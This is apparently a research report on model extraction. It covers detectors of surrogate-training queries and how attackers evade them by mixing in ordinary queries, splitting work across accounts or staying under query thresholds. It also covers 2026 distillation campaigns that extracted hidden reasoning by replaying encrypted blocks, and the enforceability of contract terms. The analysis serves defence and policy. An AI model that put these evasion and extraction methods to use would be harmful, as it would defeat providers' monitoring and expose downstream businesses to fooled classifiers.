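Tests need samples large enough to detect the differences they are looking for. Telling a transfer rate of 40% from one of 35% with reasonable reliability takes about 1,500 adversarial examples in each condition, nearly four times as many as Wallace and colleagues used. Training several surrogates per condition would show how much the result varies between training runs, and none of the text experiments reported this variation. A test should also report how much the defense harms honest customers through wrong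 answers, lost information about confidence and slower responses. The heaviest noise that He and colleagues tested gave the lowest transfer rates in their study, but no provider could sell a service with that much noise.

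## Can a provider detect the queries that train a surrogate?

A provider can also leave its answers accurate and monitor each customer's queries, raising an alarm when the pattern suggests that the customer is training a surrogate. Oliynyk and colleagues note that detection cannot protect a model on its own, because it only informs the owner, who still has to block the account or start returning false answers. The attacker keeps every answer received before then, so a monitor can stop a surrogate-based attack only if it raises the alarm before the attacker has enough answers to craft examples that transfer.

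### Distances between queries

PRADA, the detector that Juuti and colleagues built, tests whether the distances between a customer's images follow a bell curve. Distances between random points in a bounded space, such as a cube, come close to that curve, and the researchers expected ordinary customers' images to behave similarly. Attackers who use Papernot and colleagues' method send earlier images shifted by a fixed amount, so many of their distances are almost identical. PRADA handles each new image in five steps:

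1. It takes the customer's earlier images that the target put in the same class and measures the distance, pixel by pixel, to the nearest one.
2. It adds that distance to the customer's list.
3. It stores the image for later comparisons only if the distance is large enough, which leaves out near-duplicates and saves memory.
4. Once the list holds more than 100 distances, it discards any that lie more than three standard deviations from the average and computes a score $W$ for the rest.
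5. It raises an alarm if $W$ is below a threshold $\delta$.

The score comes from the Shapiro-Wilk test, a standard check for a bell curve:

$$W = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\, x_{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2}$$

Here $x_{(i)}$ are the distances in ascending order, $\bar x$ is their average, and the constants $a_i$ depend on the values that a bell curve would produce. A score near 1 means the distances fit a bell curve well. For example, distances of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 give $W = 0.99$, while four shifted copies at a distance of 2 and one new photograph at 10 give $W = 0.55$.

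Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on classifiers for handwritten digits and for 43 kinds of traffic sign. They simulated 30 honest customers who each sent 6,000 images, including digits and signs from other collections and images of random pixels. Thresholds of 0.96 for digits and 0.87 for signs produced no false alarms, and PRADA then caught attacks that alter real images after 120 to 130 queries on digits and 430 to 550 on signs. It missed one attack on signs that altered the images more. Raising the threshold to 0.94 caught that attack at 440 queries, but then a car that photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches would set off many false alarms. PRADA did not detect an attack that began with random pixels in over 5,000 queries, but the surrogates from that attack were nearly useless.

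### What the attacker has by the time of the alarm

The attacker ran out of real images after 100 queries on digits and 430 on signs, and the alarms on altered images came soon after. Juuti and colleagues also measured transfer from surrogates at several query budgets, so we can check what the attacker had gained before the alarms. The table gives their results for attackers who received only labels. Except at the largest budgets, the surrogates learned from real images alone. The crafting method varies slightly between rows, and the alterations could change each pixel by about a quarter of the range from black to white.

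| Task | Queries | Agreement with target | Transfer, any wrong answer | Transfer, a chosen wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 50 | about 70% | 20% | 5% |
| Digits | 100 | 83% | not reported | 6.5% |
| Digits | 500 | 93% | 48% | 16% |
| Digits | 102,400 | 98% | 88% | 39% |
| Traffic signs | 215 | about 18% | 91% | not reported |
| Traffic signs | 430 | 32% | not reported | 17% |
| Traffic signs | 2,150 | 47% | up to 98% | 25% |
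| Traffic signs | about 110,000 | 48% | 100% | 85% |

A surrogate trained on 215 real traffic-sign images and their labels reached a 91% transfer rate, even though it rarely agreed with the target. PRADA first raised an alarm at twice that number of queries. An attacker who sent only real images would probably not have triggered it, since ordinary sign images didn't.

The queries may explain little of the 91%, however. A quarter of the brightness range is a large change, and Juuti and colleagues give neither an independent baseline nor a random-noise control for signs. In their noise control for digits, random changes of the same maximum size fooled the classifier 7.5% of the time. The best of three crafting methods reached 57% on a surrogate built with Papernot and colleagues' attack and 102,400 queries.

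Detection removes more of the attacker's gain on digits than on signs. On digits, the surrogate probably has a transfer rate between 20% and 48% when the alarm is raised, compared with 88% if nobody stops the attacker. Blocking the account at that point would remove at least 45% of the attacker's gain, even if the independent baseline were zero. The same calculation for signs gives only 2% to 9%, although a higher baseline would raise that share.

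Monitoring works much better against an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, such as getting the target to classify a stop sign as a speed limit. Blocking the account around the first alarm would cut the targeted transfer rate from 39% to about 6.5% on digits and from 85% to about 17% on traffic signs.

Returning only labels gives a monitor little extra time, because withholding scores hurts an attacker most at query counts where a working monitor would already have raised the alarm. Full scores improved the surrogate's agreement with its target by at most three points, and they improved transfer mainly for attackers with many queries. With 50 digits, labels and scores both gave 20% transfer, while with 500 digits, labels gave 48% and scores 65%. On signs, scores added at most four points to transfer when any wrong answer counted, but at 2,150 queries they raised transfer to a wrong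 answer chosen by the attacker from 25% to 35%.

The attacks on Amazon and Google needed 800 queries, most of them shifted copies of earlier images. PRADA would probably have detected the attacks well before the last query.

### Comparing queries with the training data

PRADA relies on the attacker sending images at artificial distances from one another, a pattern that unrelated photographs from the web don't have. Pal and colleagues designed their monitor, VarDetect, to catch attackers who use such photographs too. It compares each customer's queries with the target's training data.

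VarDetect uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, in this case 32. Before launch, the provider trains it on the target's training images and on copies of them mixed with random noise. The network learns to place the originals around 0 on every number and the noisy copies around 5, so the provider needs no examples of real attacks. In service, VarDetect keeps each customer's latest 100 queries and compares them with the training images using the maximum mean discrepancy:

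$$\text{MMD} = \left\| \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\phi(a) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B}\phi(b) \right\|$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the two groups of compressed images, and $\phi$ turns each image into a larger set of features. The value is close to zero if both groups come from the same distribution, and VarDetect raises an alarm when the value exceeds a threshold. Averaging over 100 queries keeps an honest customer's single odd photograph from setting off the alarm.

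Pal and colleagues tested VarDetect on images of clothing, house numbers and traffic signs. At thresholds of 0.5 or more, it let through honest customers who sent either images like the training data or images of similar objects from classes the target had never learned, and it caught attackers who sent random pixels, altered images or web photographs. The attackers who sent web photographs were the hardest to catch. The customers were simulated, so these results don't give a false-alarm rate for a real service. VarDetect also cannot flag a customer who has sent fewer than 100 queries.

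SEAT, a later detector that Zhang, Chen and Wagner proposed in 2021, uses a different signal, the number of pairs of similar queries. *Model-Guardian* says SEAT identifies these pairs with a network that gives visually similar images similar codes.

*FDINET* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the target's internal features to detect suspicious queries. For each class, the provider picks 20 to 100 training images that the target classifies with high confidence as references. For each query, the detector measures how far the features in five of the target's layers are from those of the reference images in the predicted class. With 100 reference images, this gives 500 distances. A small classifier uses these distances to label the query as ordinary or suspicious. The detector raises an alarm if the share of suspicious queries in a batch is too high.

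Yao and colleagues compared the three detectors on small color photographs, traffic signs, faces and images of skin lesions. They split each 50,000-query attack into batches of 500. The table gives the lowest and highest share of batches that each detector flagged across the four tasks and two attacks of each type.

| Attacker's queries | PRADA | SEAT | FDINet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered versions of relevant images | 97–100% | 69–91% | 87–96% |
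| Real photographs from other collections | 0–39% | 0–65% | 80–100% |
| Images from a generator | 1–34% | 75–90% | 100% |
| Honest customers' batches wrongly flagged | up to 36% | 0–4% | 0% |

PRADA had a 36% false-alarm rate on the small color photographs, but zero in its own tests on digits and signs. With batches of 50, FDINet still flagged 80% to 100% of the attackers' batches, while PRADA flagged none. But PRADA doesn't run its test until it has more than 100 distances, so that comparison doesn't show how well PRADA works.

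The tests also gave FDINet an advantage that a real provider may not have. Its classifier needs examples of suspicious images, and on three of the four tasks Yao and colleagues took them from the collection that the simulated attacker used, though not the same images. On faces, where the collections differed, FDINet still flagged 93% of the batches of photographs. The honest customers' images came from the same kind of data as the target's training images. A customer's images from unusual cameras or of foreign road signs might look much more like an attacker's.

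Smaller batches trigger alarms sooner but produce more false ones. On the small color photographs, FDINet wrongly flagged up to 4.1% of honest batches of 50. At that rate, if errors in different batches were independent, an honest customer who sent 5,000 queries would have a 98% chance of at least one false alarm. A provider would therefore have to wait for several alarms before blocking anyone, and an attacker could keep sending queries in the meantime.

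*Model-Guardian*, a 2025 detector, recognizes generated images by traces that real photographs lack. It flagged at least 97% of attackers' batches of 50 images, with false alarms under 1%. Yet it ends a customer's access only after 50,000 queries, and only if more than half of them were suspicious. Until then, the attacker receives flattened scores that keep the correct top answer, and can train on that answer alone. The threshold is a small fraction of the 10 to 20 million queries available to the attackers in the tests, but Papernot and colleagues' attack on Amazon used only 800 queries, far below it.

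Like *Model-Guardian*, Yao and colleagues measured surrogate accuracy and detection rates but did not test adversarial examples on the target.

### Queries that look ordinary

All these monitors depend on some difference between an attacker's queries and a customer's. The attacker can reduce that difference by sending natural inputs or mixing in harmless ones. Juuti and colleagues estimated that attackers who knew how PRADA worked would need at least 4 to 11 times as many queries to stay below its threshold. Several simple ways of producing the extra queries failed to evade PRADA. Evading FDINet took about 2.5 to 5.8 times as many queries. The increase would be a heavy burden for an attacker who needs millions of queries, but for one who needs 1,600, ten times as many would cost $16 to $160 at 2018 prices for image-classification services.

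An attacker can also divide the queries among many accounts, which PRADA's designers concede would defeat it. To detect this, Yao and colleagues test whether two accounts' queries resemble each other in the target model's internal features, and report over 91% accuracy at identifying accounts that work together. But each account in that test sent 50,000 queries. An attacker who needs only a few hundred queries in total can send so few from each account that a monitor has almost nothing to compare.

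*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, used about a million real chat messages to study whether monitors can detect extraction of language models when the queries are spread across accounts. In each simulated campaign, 50 accounts together sent about 1,640 queries a week. Monitors that judged each account separately caught the campaigns in at most 1% of weeks. A monitor that searched for groups of accounts with unusually similar interests caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with a false-alarm rate of about 2%. When the accounts also sent natural prompts, the best version of this monitor caught them in 50% to 96% of weeks.

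These figures probably overstate what a large provider could achieve, because the 50 accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts under examination. When attackers' accounts made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms low. Fifty accounts among 100,000 would make up 0.05%. The monitor also mistook customers who were evaluating the model for attackers. Groups of 3 or 10 accounts that sent a standard set of math questions triggered it in about 80% of weeks.

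In Khilar's tests, query campaigns that escaped every detector improved the surrogate's math skill at most 42% as much as an easily detected campaign did. The smaller gain matters to someone stealing the model's abilities, but Khilar didn't test whether adversarial attacks built on the weaker surrogates still work.

### How much any monitor can learn from queries

Some campaigns may be impossible to detect from queries at all. If a third party offers cheap access to a model and keeps the answers, the queries come from real users with real requests. Khilar gives a simple bound for such cases. Suppose an innocent group of customers behaves exactly like the attacker's accounts in a share $\pi$ of weeks. A monitor that catches the attacker with probability $\beta$ must also flag the innocent group with probability $\beta$ whenever it appears, so its false-alarm rate is at least $\pi\beta$. If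 the provider tolerates false alarms in at most a share $\alpha$ of weeks, then

$$\beta \le \frac{\alpha}{\pi}$$

With $\alpha = 1\%$ and $\pi = 20\%$, the monitor catches the attacker at most 5% of the time. This bound assumes that the two groups' queries follow the same distribution, that other customers' traffic is independent of these queries, and that the provider has no other evidence, such as payment details or network addresses. If innocent groups like this are very rare, the bound does not limit how often the monitor catches the attacker.

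Even when an attack changes traffic only slightly, a monitor can catch it by collecting evidence for longer. Khilar uses the standard result that the best test needs about $\ln(1/\alpha)/D$ weeks on average, where $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate and $D$ measures how much a week of traffic with the attack differs from a week without it. With $\alpha = 1\%$ and $D = 0.25$, that is about 18 weeks. A thief who collects answers for months might get caught, but an attacker who needs only a few hundred answers could finish in the first week.

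Ari Karchmer argued in 2023 that defenses that only observe queries face a limit even when the two kinds of traffic differ. If a small decision tree (a branching series of simple tests) could represent the target model, no efficient defense of this kind can both leave ordinary customers free to use the service and reliably prevent extraction. The proof assumes that learning parity with noise is hard. This is the problem of recovering a hidden string of bits from many random equations about it, some of which are wrong, and cryptographers widely believe that no fast method exists. An attacker can use that difficulty to hide the purpose of the queries, much as encryption hides a message, and still learn from the answers. The theorem does not establish that an attacker can do this to a large neural network, and it concerns copying a model, not transferring adversarial examples from the copy,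 so a monitor might still reduce transfer in practice.

### Detecting the attack itself

Monitors like PRADA try to detect the queries that train a surrogate. Detecting the adversarial examples that the attacker later sends to the target is a separate problem, because there may be very few of them. An attacker who works on the target directly needs many queries for each example, which gives a monitor more to examine. Juuti and colleagues calculated that one such method takes several thousand queries per example on digits and several hundred on traffic signs. With a surrogate, the attacker does all the trial and error on their own computer and can send only the finished example to the target.

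At a transfer rate of 91%, the attacker's first attempt will usually work. At 20%, if attempts are independent, the attacker needs five on average and has a 96% chance of at least one success in 14. PRADA would not have started its test by then. The attacker can also send these attempts from a different account than the training queries, and an attacker with an independently trained surrogate sends no training queries.

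Stopping these attacks means judging each input separately, which is a different task from detecting extraction. The two tasks overlap when attackers use Papernot and colleagues' method, because the shifted images that train the surrogate are also adversarial examples for it. But a detector of altered inputs won't flag the queries of an attacker who trains a surrogate on real photographs. It may also be unreliable against the final attack, since Pal and colleagues cite work by Carlini and Wagner showing that such detectors are easy to fool.

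Detection is also less accurate when a provider judges one input at a time, because it can't average over many. When *Model-Guardian*'s detector examined single images, it flagged 95% of the generated ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the real ones. With batches of 50 images, it flagged 97% to 100% of the generated batches and at most 0.6% of the real ones. At the single-image error rate, a provider that refused every flagged input would turn away one in 25 legitimate requests.

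## What do frontier providers' anti-distillation measures cover in 2026?

In 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each described real distillation campaigns they had found and how they had responded, whereas academic detectors have mostly been tested on simulated attackers. The companies' measures mainly protect the reasoning a model writes out before it answers and the model's broad range of abilities, which takes a very large number of answers to copy. An attacker who wants a surrogate for crafting adversarial examples may not need to copy either. Almost all the figures in these disclosures come from the companies' own logs and tests, which outsiders can't check.

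### The campaigns they reported

The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February included over 13 million from MiniMax, over 3.4 million from Moonshot AI and over 150,000 from DeepSeek. All three laboratories concentrated on Claude's strongest abilities, such as coding and using software tools. DeepSeek also asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produced reasoning text to train on.

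A single distillation query can look harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with transparent reasoning. The campaigns were detectable because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of such a prompt tens of thousands of times. Anthropic searched for these patterns with classifiers and with tools that link accounts to one another, then traced the accounts to the laboratories through network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic. The laboratories bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation queries with unrelated customers' requests.

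In the same month, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) described a smaller campaign of over 100,000 prompts intended to make Gemini print its full reasoning, which users normally see only as a summary. The prompts told Gemini to think in the language of the user's question, and Google inferred from their breadth that the attacker wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognized the attack in real time and protected the reasoning.

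Google also mentions defenses that "can degrade student model performance", where a student is a model trained on another model's outputs. This is the closest any of the three companies comes to describing the output perturbation studied in the academic literature, but Google doesn't explain how these defenses work or how much they degrade the student. Distillers may also notice such defenses. The NSA, CISA and FBI say in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory, that the companies behind these campaigns check the quality of the answers they collect to detect countermeasures.

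In July, OpenAI found a campaign to distill its models. The company dates the first activity to the start of that month in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September. Tom's Hardware reported in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* that OpenAI counted 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users on July 24 and 25. That is only about four requests per user. OpenAI attributed the core of the activity to people associated with Moonshot and said that not all the attempts had succeeded.

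### How providers lock up the reasoning

The July campaign exploited the way an API handles reasoning text. A model may need its earlier reasoning to continue a conversation, but the provider doesn't want to store it or show it to the customer. So the API encrypts the reasoning and sends the encrypted block to the customer's software, which returns it with the next request. The attackers copied a block from one conversation into another and asked the model there to write out its contents, so they didn't have to break the encryption.

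Independent researchers had found a related weakness. They gave a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same provider, which wrote it out in plain text. The attack worked on OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's services in early July. According to Tom's Hardware, it no longer worked after the companies acknowledged the researchers' report. This is the only evidence from outside the companies that any of their measures had an effect, and it covers only this attack.

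Anthropic announced a broader set of controls on October 12. KultureGeek, in *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, a French account of the announcement, describes three layers:

1. Anthropic restricts where reasoning can travel. On two recent models, API accounts created since August 31 can no longer edit certain earlier parts of a conversation. Older models with weaker protections can't read the reasoning of newer ones, and for Claude Sonnet 5.5 only the organization that made a request can use the resulting reasoning.
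2. A two-stage classifier looks for requests that try to extract reasoning, whether directly or by indirect means such as asking for a translation of it.
3. Anthropic links signals from different accounts, including similar wording, payment methods and timing, and bans the accounts involved. It says it has banned tens of thousands, some of them less than two hours after a campaign began.

Anthropic claims that, because of these measures, the number of reasoning tokens (small pieces of text) that distillers extract is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before", according to *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* in The Straits Times. The company can count only the extraction it detects, so the figure leaves out any campaign that both its old and new detectors missed. Some distillers may also have moved to other providers.

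The false-positive rate, which Anthropic puts below 0.1%, is the share of legitimate requests that the classifier blocks by mistake. It doesn't measure how many attacks the classifier misses. At a rate of 0.1%, the classifier would wrongly block 10,000 of every ten million legitimate requests. According to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*, Anthropic says it doesn't know how long the defenses will hold against new techniques and has not yet faced an extremely sophisticated and persistent attempt.

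OpenAI's test was harder on its own defenses because the simulated attackers adapted to them. In November, OpenAI reported in *Combatting adversarial distillation* that attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request had succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. The Spanish news site OKDiario reports in *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) that the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9% in a second test, which tried to recover the reasoning behind the current request, and that OpenAI used six attacker models.

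If each rate is the chance of success on a single independent attempt, an attacker needs an average of about 500 attempts instead of 2 in the first test, and about 111 instead of 4 in the second. Making 500 attempts for each piece of reasoning would also create far more activity for OpenAI's account monitors to detect. However, OpenAI ran the tests itself, and real attackers may find methods that its six models didn't.

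### What the service still returns

The companies can hide a model's reasoning because customers don't need most of it, but they can't hide the answers. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes in a commentary that distillers mostly receive the kind of output that any legitimate user could get.

For a surrogate-based attack, the ordinary answer may be enough. The attacks on MetaMind, Amazon and Google used visible labels and nothing else.

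A hypothetical attacker who wants a general model to describe an altered photograph wrongly could send it 2,000 ordinary photographs and train a surrogate on the captions. The measures described so far would not stop this. The new controls on encrypted reasoning don't matter because the attacker never touches it. The requests give the reasoning-extraction classifier nothing to flag, and the captions contain no leaked reasoning for OpenAI's output checks to detect. The attacker may be violating the terms of service, but in account monitoring the traffic would look like that of one customer captioning photographs, as many businesses do. The captions may still not be informative enough to produce a useful surrogate.

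Attackers have a harder time when they want to get a forbidden request past a provider's filter. They could send many requests, record which ones the service blocks, and train a small surrogate on the results. Each reply is then a hard label, blocked or answered, and finding the filter's boundary takes many blocked requests, which are what providers watch for. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* lists account bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries among Anthropic's responses to persistent abusers. Since September 24, Anthropic has charged for certain blocked requests even when the model has produced no answer. It introduced the charges to make repeated extraction attempts expensive, and they could also make it more expensive to map a filter, depending on which filters they cover.

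Hiding the reasoning could still weaken a surrogate somewhat. Reasoning text contains more detail than the answer alone about how a model reached it, just as confidence scores contain more information than a label. Withholding scores reduced transfer in He and colleagues' experiments on text classifiers, but it is unknown whether withholding reasoning has a similar effect.

OpenAI has studied how withholding a model's reasoning affects the transfer of its capabilities. It trained copies of one student model on a stronger model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy received the exact reasoning, while the other received only what users normally see, which OpenAI defines as final answers, reasoning summaries and interactions with tools. The copy trained on the exact reasoning usually did better after the first round of training. After further training, OKDiario reports,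 it stayed ahead only when both copies could use the largest amount of computation tested, and the other copy did better with less computation.

OpenAI concludes that protecting a model's reasoning may limit how much cyberattack capability passes to a student model. Its results also suggest that visible output alone can train a capable student, at least at smaller computing budgets. OpenAI measured how well the two students did the tasks and did not test whether adversarial attacks built on them transfer to the original model.

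### Hundreds of queries or millions

Published surrogate-based attacks on narrow classifiers used far fewer queries than the campaigns that providers report.

| Attack or campaign | Queries | Compared with 800 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic-sign classifier (Juuti and colleagues) | 215 | about a quarter |
| Amazon and Google digit classifiers (Papernot and colleagues) | 800 | the same |
| MetaMind digit classifier (Papernot and colleagues) | about 6,400 | 8 times |
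| Campaign against OpenAI, two peak days in July 2026 | 16,000 | 20 times |
| Campaign against Google's Gemini | over 100,000 | 125 times |
| DeepSeek's campaign against Claude | over 150,000 | about 190 times |
| Moonshot's campaign against Claude | over 3.4 million | 4,250 times |
| MiniMax's campaign against Claude | over 13 million | 16,250 times |

The comparison suggests that a surrogate-based attacker could stay far below the scale at which providers have been catching distillers, but no provider or researcher has tested this inference on a 2026 frontier model. The first three rows concern classifiers that choose among 10 or 43 classes, and the attacks changed the images a good deal. A general model can answer almost any question in free text, and a surrogate would need far more data to imitate all of that behavior. The distillers in the campaigns may also have sent more queries than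 they needed.

However, the attacker doesn't need to imitate all of a general model's behavior, only how it responds to one kind of input, such as pictures of road signs. A paragraph of text can also reveal much more than a label, so 800 answers from a language model may be more useful to an attacker than 800 labels from a classifier. Liu and colleagues trained their surrogates of language models on the replies to only 1,000 prompts, though they didn't test whether attacks built on the surrogates transferred to the original models.

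The difference in scale also means that the same percentage reduction could stop distillation but leave enough data for a surrogate attack. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, observes that a student model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the distiller can obtain. Removing 99% of the data could therefore ruin a distillation campaign. Anthropic's 99% figure covers only reasoning tokens, but if a defense cut all useful answers by that much, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would shrink to 130,000, more than 160 times the number used in the attacks on Amazon and Google. DeepSeek's 150,000 would shrink to 1,500, which is also more than those attacks used.

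Providers are also more likely to notice large campaigns than small ones, because their detectors rely on volume and repetition. Small surrogate-building campaigns could be absent from the disclosures either because they are rare or because nobody noticed them.

### What makes extraction more expensive

Usage caps, bans and checks on new accounts make every kind of extraction more expensive, whatever the attacker plans to do with the answers. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, which it says fraudsters exploited most. OpenAI also strengthened its signup controls after the July campaign. *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* (Asianet Newsable) reports that OpenAI's weekly enforcement now covers thousands to tens of thousands of accounts.

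The cost rises with the number of queries, however. Let $N$ be the number of queries an attacker needs, $p$ the price of each, $q$ the number one account can send before a cap or ban stops it, and $c$ the cost of obtaining another account. The total is roughly

$$N p + \frac{N}{q}\,c$$

Suppose, for illustration, that each account can send 50 queries and costs $20 to replace. A distiller who wants 13 million answers needs 260,000 accounts, which cost $5.2 million before query fees. An attacker who wants 800 answers needs 16 accounts, which cost $320. A cap that low would shut out many honest developers, so real limits are likely to be looser. In the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February, the average account sent about 670 exchanges. At that rate, two accounts would cover 800 queries.

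Fast bans have the same problem. Anthropic's best response time of under two hours is fast compared with a campaign that has to run for weeks. But one account sending a query every nine seconds would finish 800 queries in two hours, and it might never be noticed.

Caps and bans can help more if the attacker needs a long series of trial inputs or has to build a new surrogate each time the provider changes its model. They don't help against someone who gets answers without opening an account. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes buyers who purchase logs of other people's conversations with a model. An attacker can't choose the questions in such logs. This would matter for a method that queries near the target's decision boundary, but it matters less for one that trains on ordinary inputs, as several of the attacks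 on text and image classifiers did.

Protection also varies between models. According to KultureGeek, Anthropic's two-stage classifier runs on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and on recent versions of the larger Opus and Fable models. Anthropic plans to extend it to any future model strong enough to interest distillers, but less advanced models don't necessarily have it. That makes sense for preventing theft, since few competitors would want to copy an old model. But a business may use one of these cheaper models to screen images or sort customer messages, and an attacker who wants to fool the business has to match the model it uses.

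The disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google mostly concern their own services, but many narrow classifiers like those researchers have attacked belong to smaller companies. Google advises organizations that sell access to models to monitor their APIs for extraction, and gives the example of a competitor copying a model built for financial analysis. John Hultquist, Google's head of security analysis, has warned that smaller companies face the same risk of cloning, as The Decoder reported in *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

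### Whether any provider has measured transfer

None of these disclosures includes a transfer rate, though a provider may have measured transfer privately or published the result elsewhere. Anthropic counts extracted reasoning tokens and banned accounts, OpenAI measures how often attackers recover reasoning and how capable a student model becomes, and Google gives the number of prompts in a campaign.

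Google states that extraction does not typically put average users at risk, because it does not threaten the "confidentiality, availability, or integrity" of the service. That is reasonable when someone copies a financial model only to sell it, because the original's answers don't change. However, an attacker who uses the copy to craft inputs that mislead the original does threaten the service's integrity. Google may well handle adversarial inputs through other safeguards, but its account of extraction risk leaves out this use of a copy.

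OpenAI could measure directly how distillation affects the transfer of adversarial attacks, because it has already trained two students from the same starting model, one with the exact reasoning and one with only the visible output. It could craft adversarial inputs on each student and on the starting model, then compare how often they succeed against the teacher. The gap between the two students would show how much hiding the reasoning reduces transfer. The gap between the starting model and the student trained with only the visible output would show how much an attacker can still gain from ordinary answers.

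## Do contractual bans on distillation stop attackers?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers from training competing models on their models' outputs. These bans can deter a company that has assets and a reputation to lose, but they probably stop few people who are planning an attack. Their wording also doesn't clearly cover a small surrogate that the attacker never sells or shares.

### What the terms forbid

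OpenAI has separate terms for individuals and companies. The table compares the company terms, called *Business terms*, with Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*.

| Terms | Ban on competing models | Ban on extraction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals | Using outputs to develop models that compete with OpenAI | Trying to discover the services' underlying components, including models; extracting data or outputs automatically |
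| OpenAI, businesses | Using outputs to develop models that compete with its products and services | "Model extraction or stealing attacks", or otherwise trying to discover underlying components |
| Anthropic, businesses | Building a competing product, including training competing models | Reverse engineering or duplicating the services |
| Google, Gemini API | Developing models that compete with the services | Reverse engineering, extracting or replicating any component, including the models |

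OpenAI's terms for individuals also forbid customers from getting around rate limits or bypassing "protective measures or safety mitigations". Spreading queries over many accounts to stay under a limit would break the rule on rate limits, but sending 800 queries from one paid API account probably would not.

### Is a surrogate a competing model?

A private network that labels road signs is hard to call a competitor to ChatGPT or Gemini, because it takes no customers from them. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023), an older version, explicitly allowed such networks. Customers could use outputs to train models that "categorize, classify, or organize data", as long as they didn't distribute or sell the models. Most surrogates in published attacks on image and text classifiers fit that description. OpenAI's services agreement for businesses also has a "Permitted Exception" to its ban on competing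 models. If the exception still covers private classifiers, an attacker who trains one on a GPT model's labels doesn't violate the ban.

Other terms have been broader. Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) barred customers from using its services to develop any machine-learning model, whether or not it competed with Google's. That would have covered every surrogate, as well as models such as a shop's spam filter. An archived version of Anthropic's consumer terms is ambiguous. It forbids developing products that compete with Anthropic's, "including to develop or train any" AI models. The second phrase could be an example of the first, which would limit the ban to competing models, or a separate rule that covers all models.

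The bans on extraction fit a surrogate better, though their wording is open to dispute. Researchers call what the attacker does "model extraction". But OpenAI's clause continues "or otherwise attempt to discover the source code or underlying components", which suggests that it concerns finding out what is inside the model. A surrogate trained on labels doesn't reveal the target's weights or architecture. Google's ban on replicating a model fits more closely, because it doesn't require the copier to discover anything. Under Anthropic's terms, a court would have to decide whether a small classifier that imitates Claude on one kind of photograph "duplicates" the service.

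Using a surrogate to attack ChatGPT may break the terms even if building the surrogate does not. An attacker who uses a surrogate to get forbidden content out of ChatGPT is bypassing a safety mitigation, wherever the surrogate came from. But a customer who sends an altered photograph that only makes ChatGPT describe it wrongly may not be bypassing a safety mitigation.

### What a breach costs the attacker

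A provider can respond to a breach by closing the account, suing, or relying on the threat of either. It can close an account without going to court, but may do so too late to stop the attacker.

A lawsuit is poorly suited to this kind of attack. Damages for breach of contract normally compensate the provider for its own loss, and if the attacker paid for the 800 queries, the provider has lost almost nothing from the building of the surrogate. The serious harm comes later and may fall on someone else, such as a business whose image screening the attacker fools. The provider also has to identify the attacker, which is difficult if the attacker opened the account under a false name.

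The deterrent effect depends on what the attacker stands to lose. Let $q$ be the chance that the provider identifies the attacker and wins in court, $D$ the damages and $A$ the assets that the provider could actually collect. Then

$$\text{expected penalty} = q \cdot \min(D, A)$$

Suppose the damages are $20 million. A company with $500 million in assets and a 25% chance of losing in court faces an expected penalty of $5 million, enough to make its lawyers object. A person with $10,000 in assets can lose at most that amount, so with a 1% chance of being caught, the expected penalty is $100. Someone who plans to use the adversarial examples for fraud already risks prison, and a contract adds little to that risk.

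Contracts bind only the people who agree to them. Tom's Hardware has reported a trade in chat logs, and someone who buys other people's logs may never have accepted the provider's terms. The developer Hartford, in *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses*, argues that OpenAI's terms give users ownership of their outputs, so users can publish them under an open license and OpenAI's restrictions don't follow the data. That is a developer's reading, and courts may not have adopted it. The seller may still be in breach, because Anthropic's commercial terms forbid supporting a third party's attempt to do what the terms prohibit.

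### Would a court enforce the bans?

The bans may not be legally enforceable even against someone who accepted them. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) observe that users constantly break such terms, but companies had only suspended accounts and not sought damages or court orders. No provider seems to have won a judgment or announced a settlement over distillation since then.

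Henderson and Lemley doubt these terms mainly because model outputs mostly don't qualify for copyright. A provider that forbids others to reuse its outputs is therefore trying to get by contract a right that copyright law doesn't grant. In the United States, federal copyright law can override state contract claims that do this. Henderson and Lemley consider bans on competition even harder to enforce than bans on harmful uses. If they are right, a provider would have a better case against a customer who bypassed its safety measures than against one who trained a rival model, although providers usually rely on the ban on competition to stop distillers.

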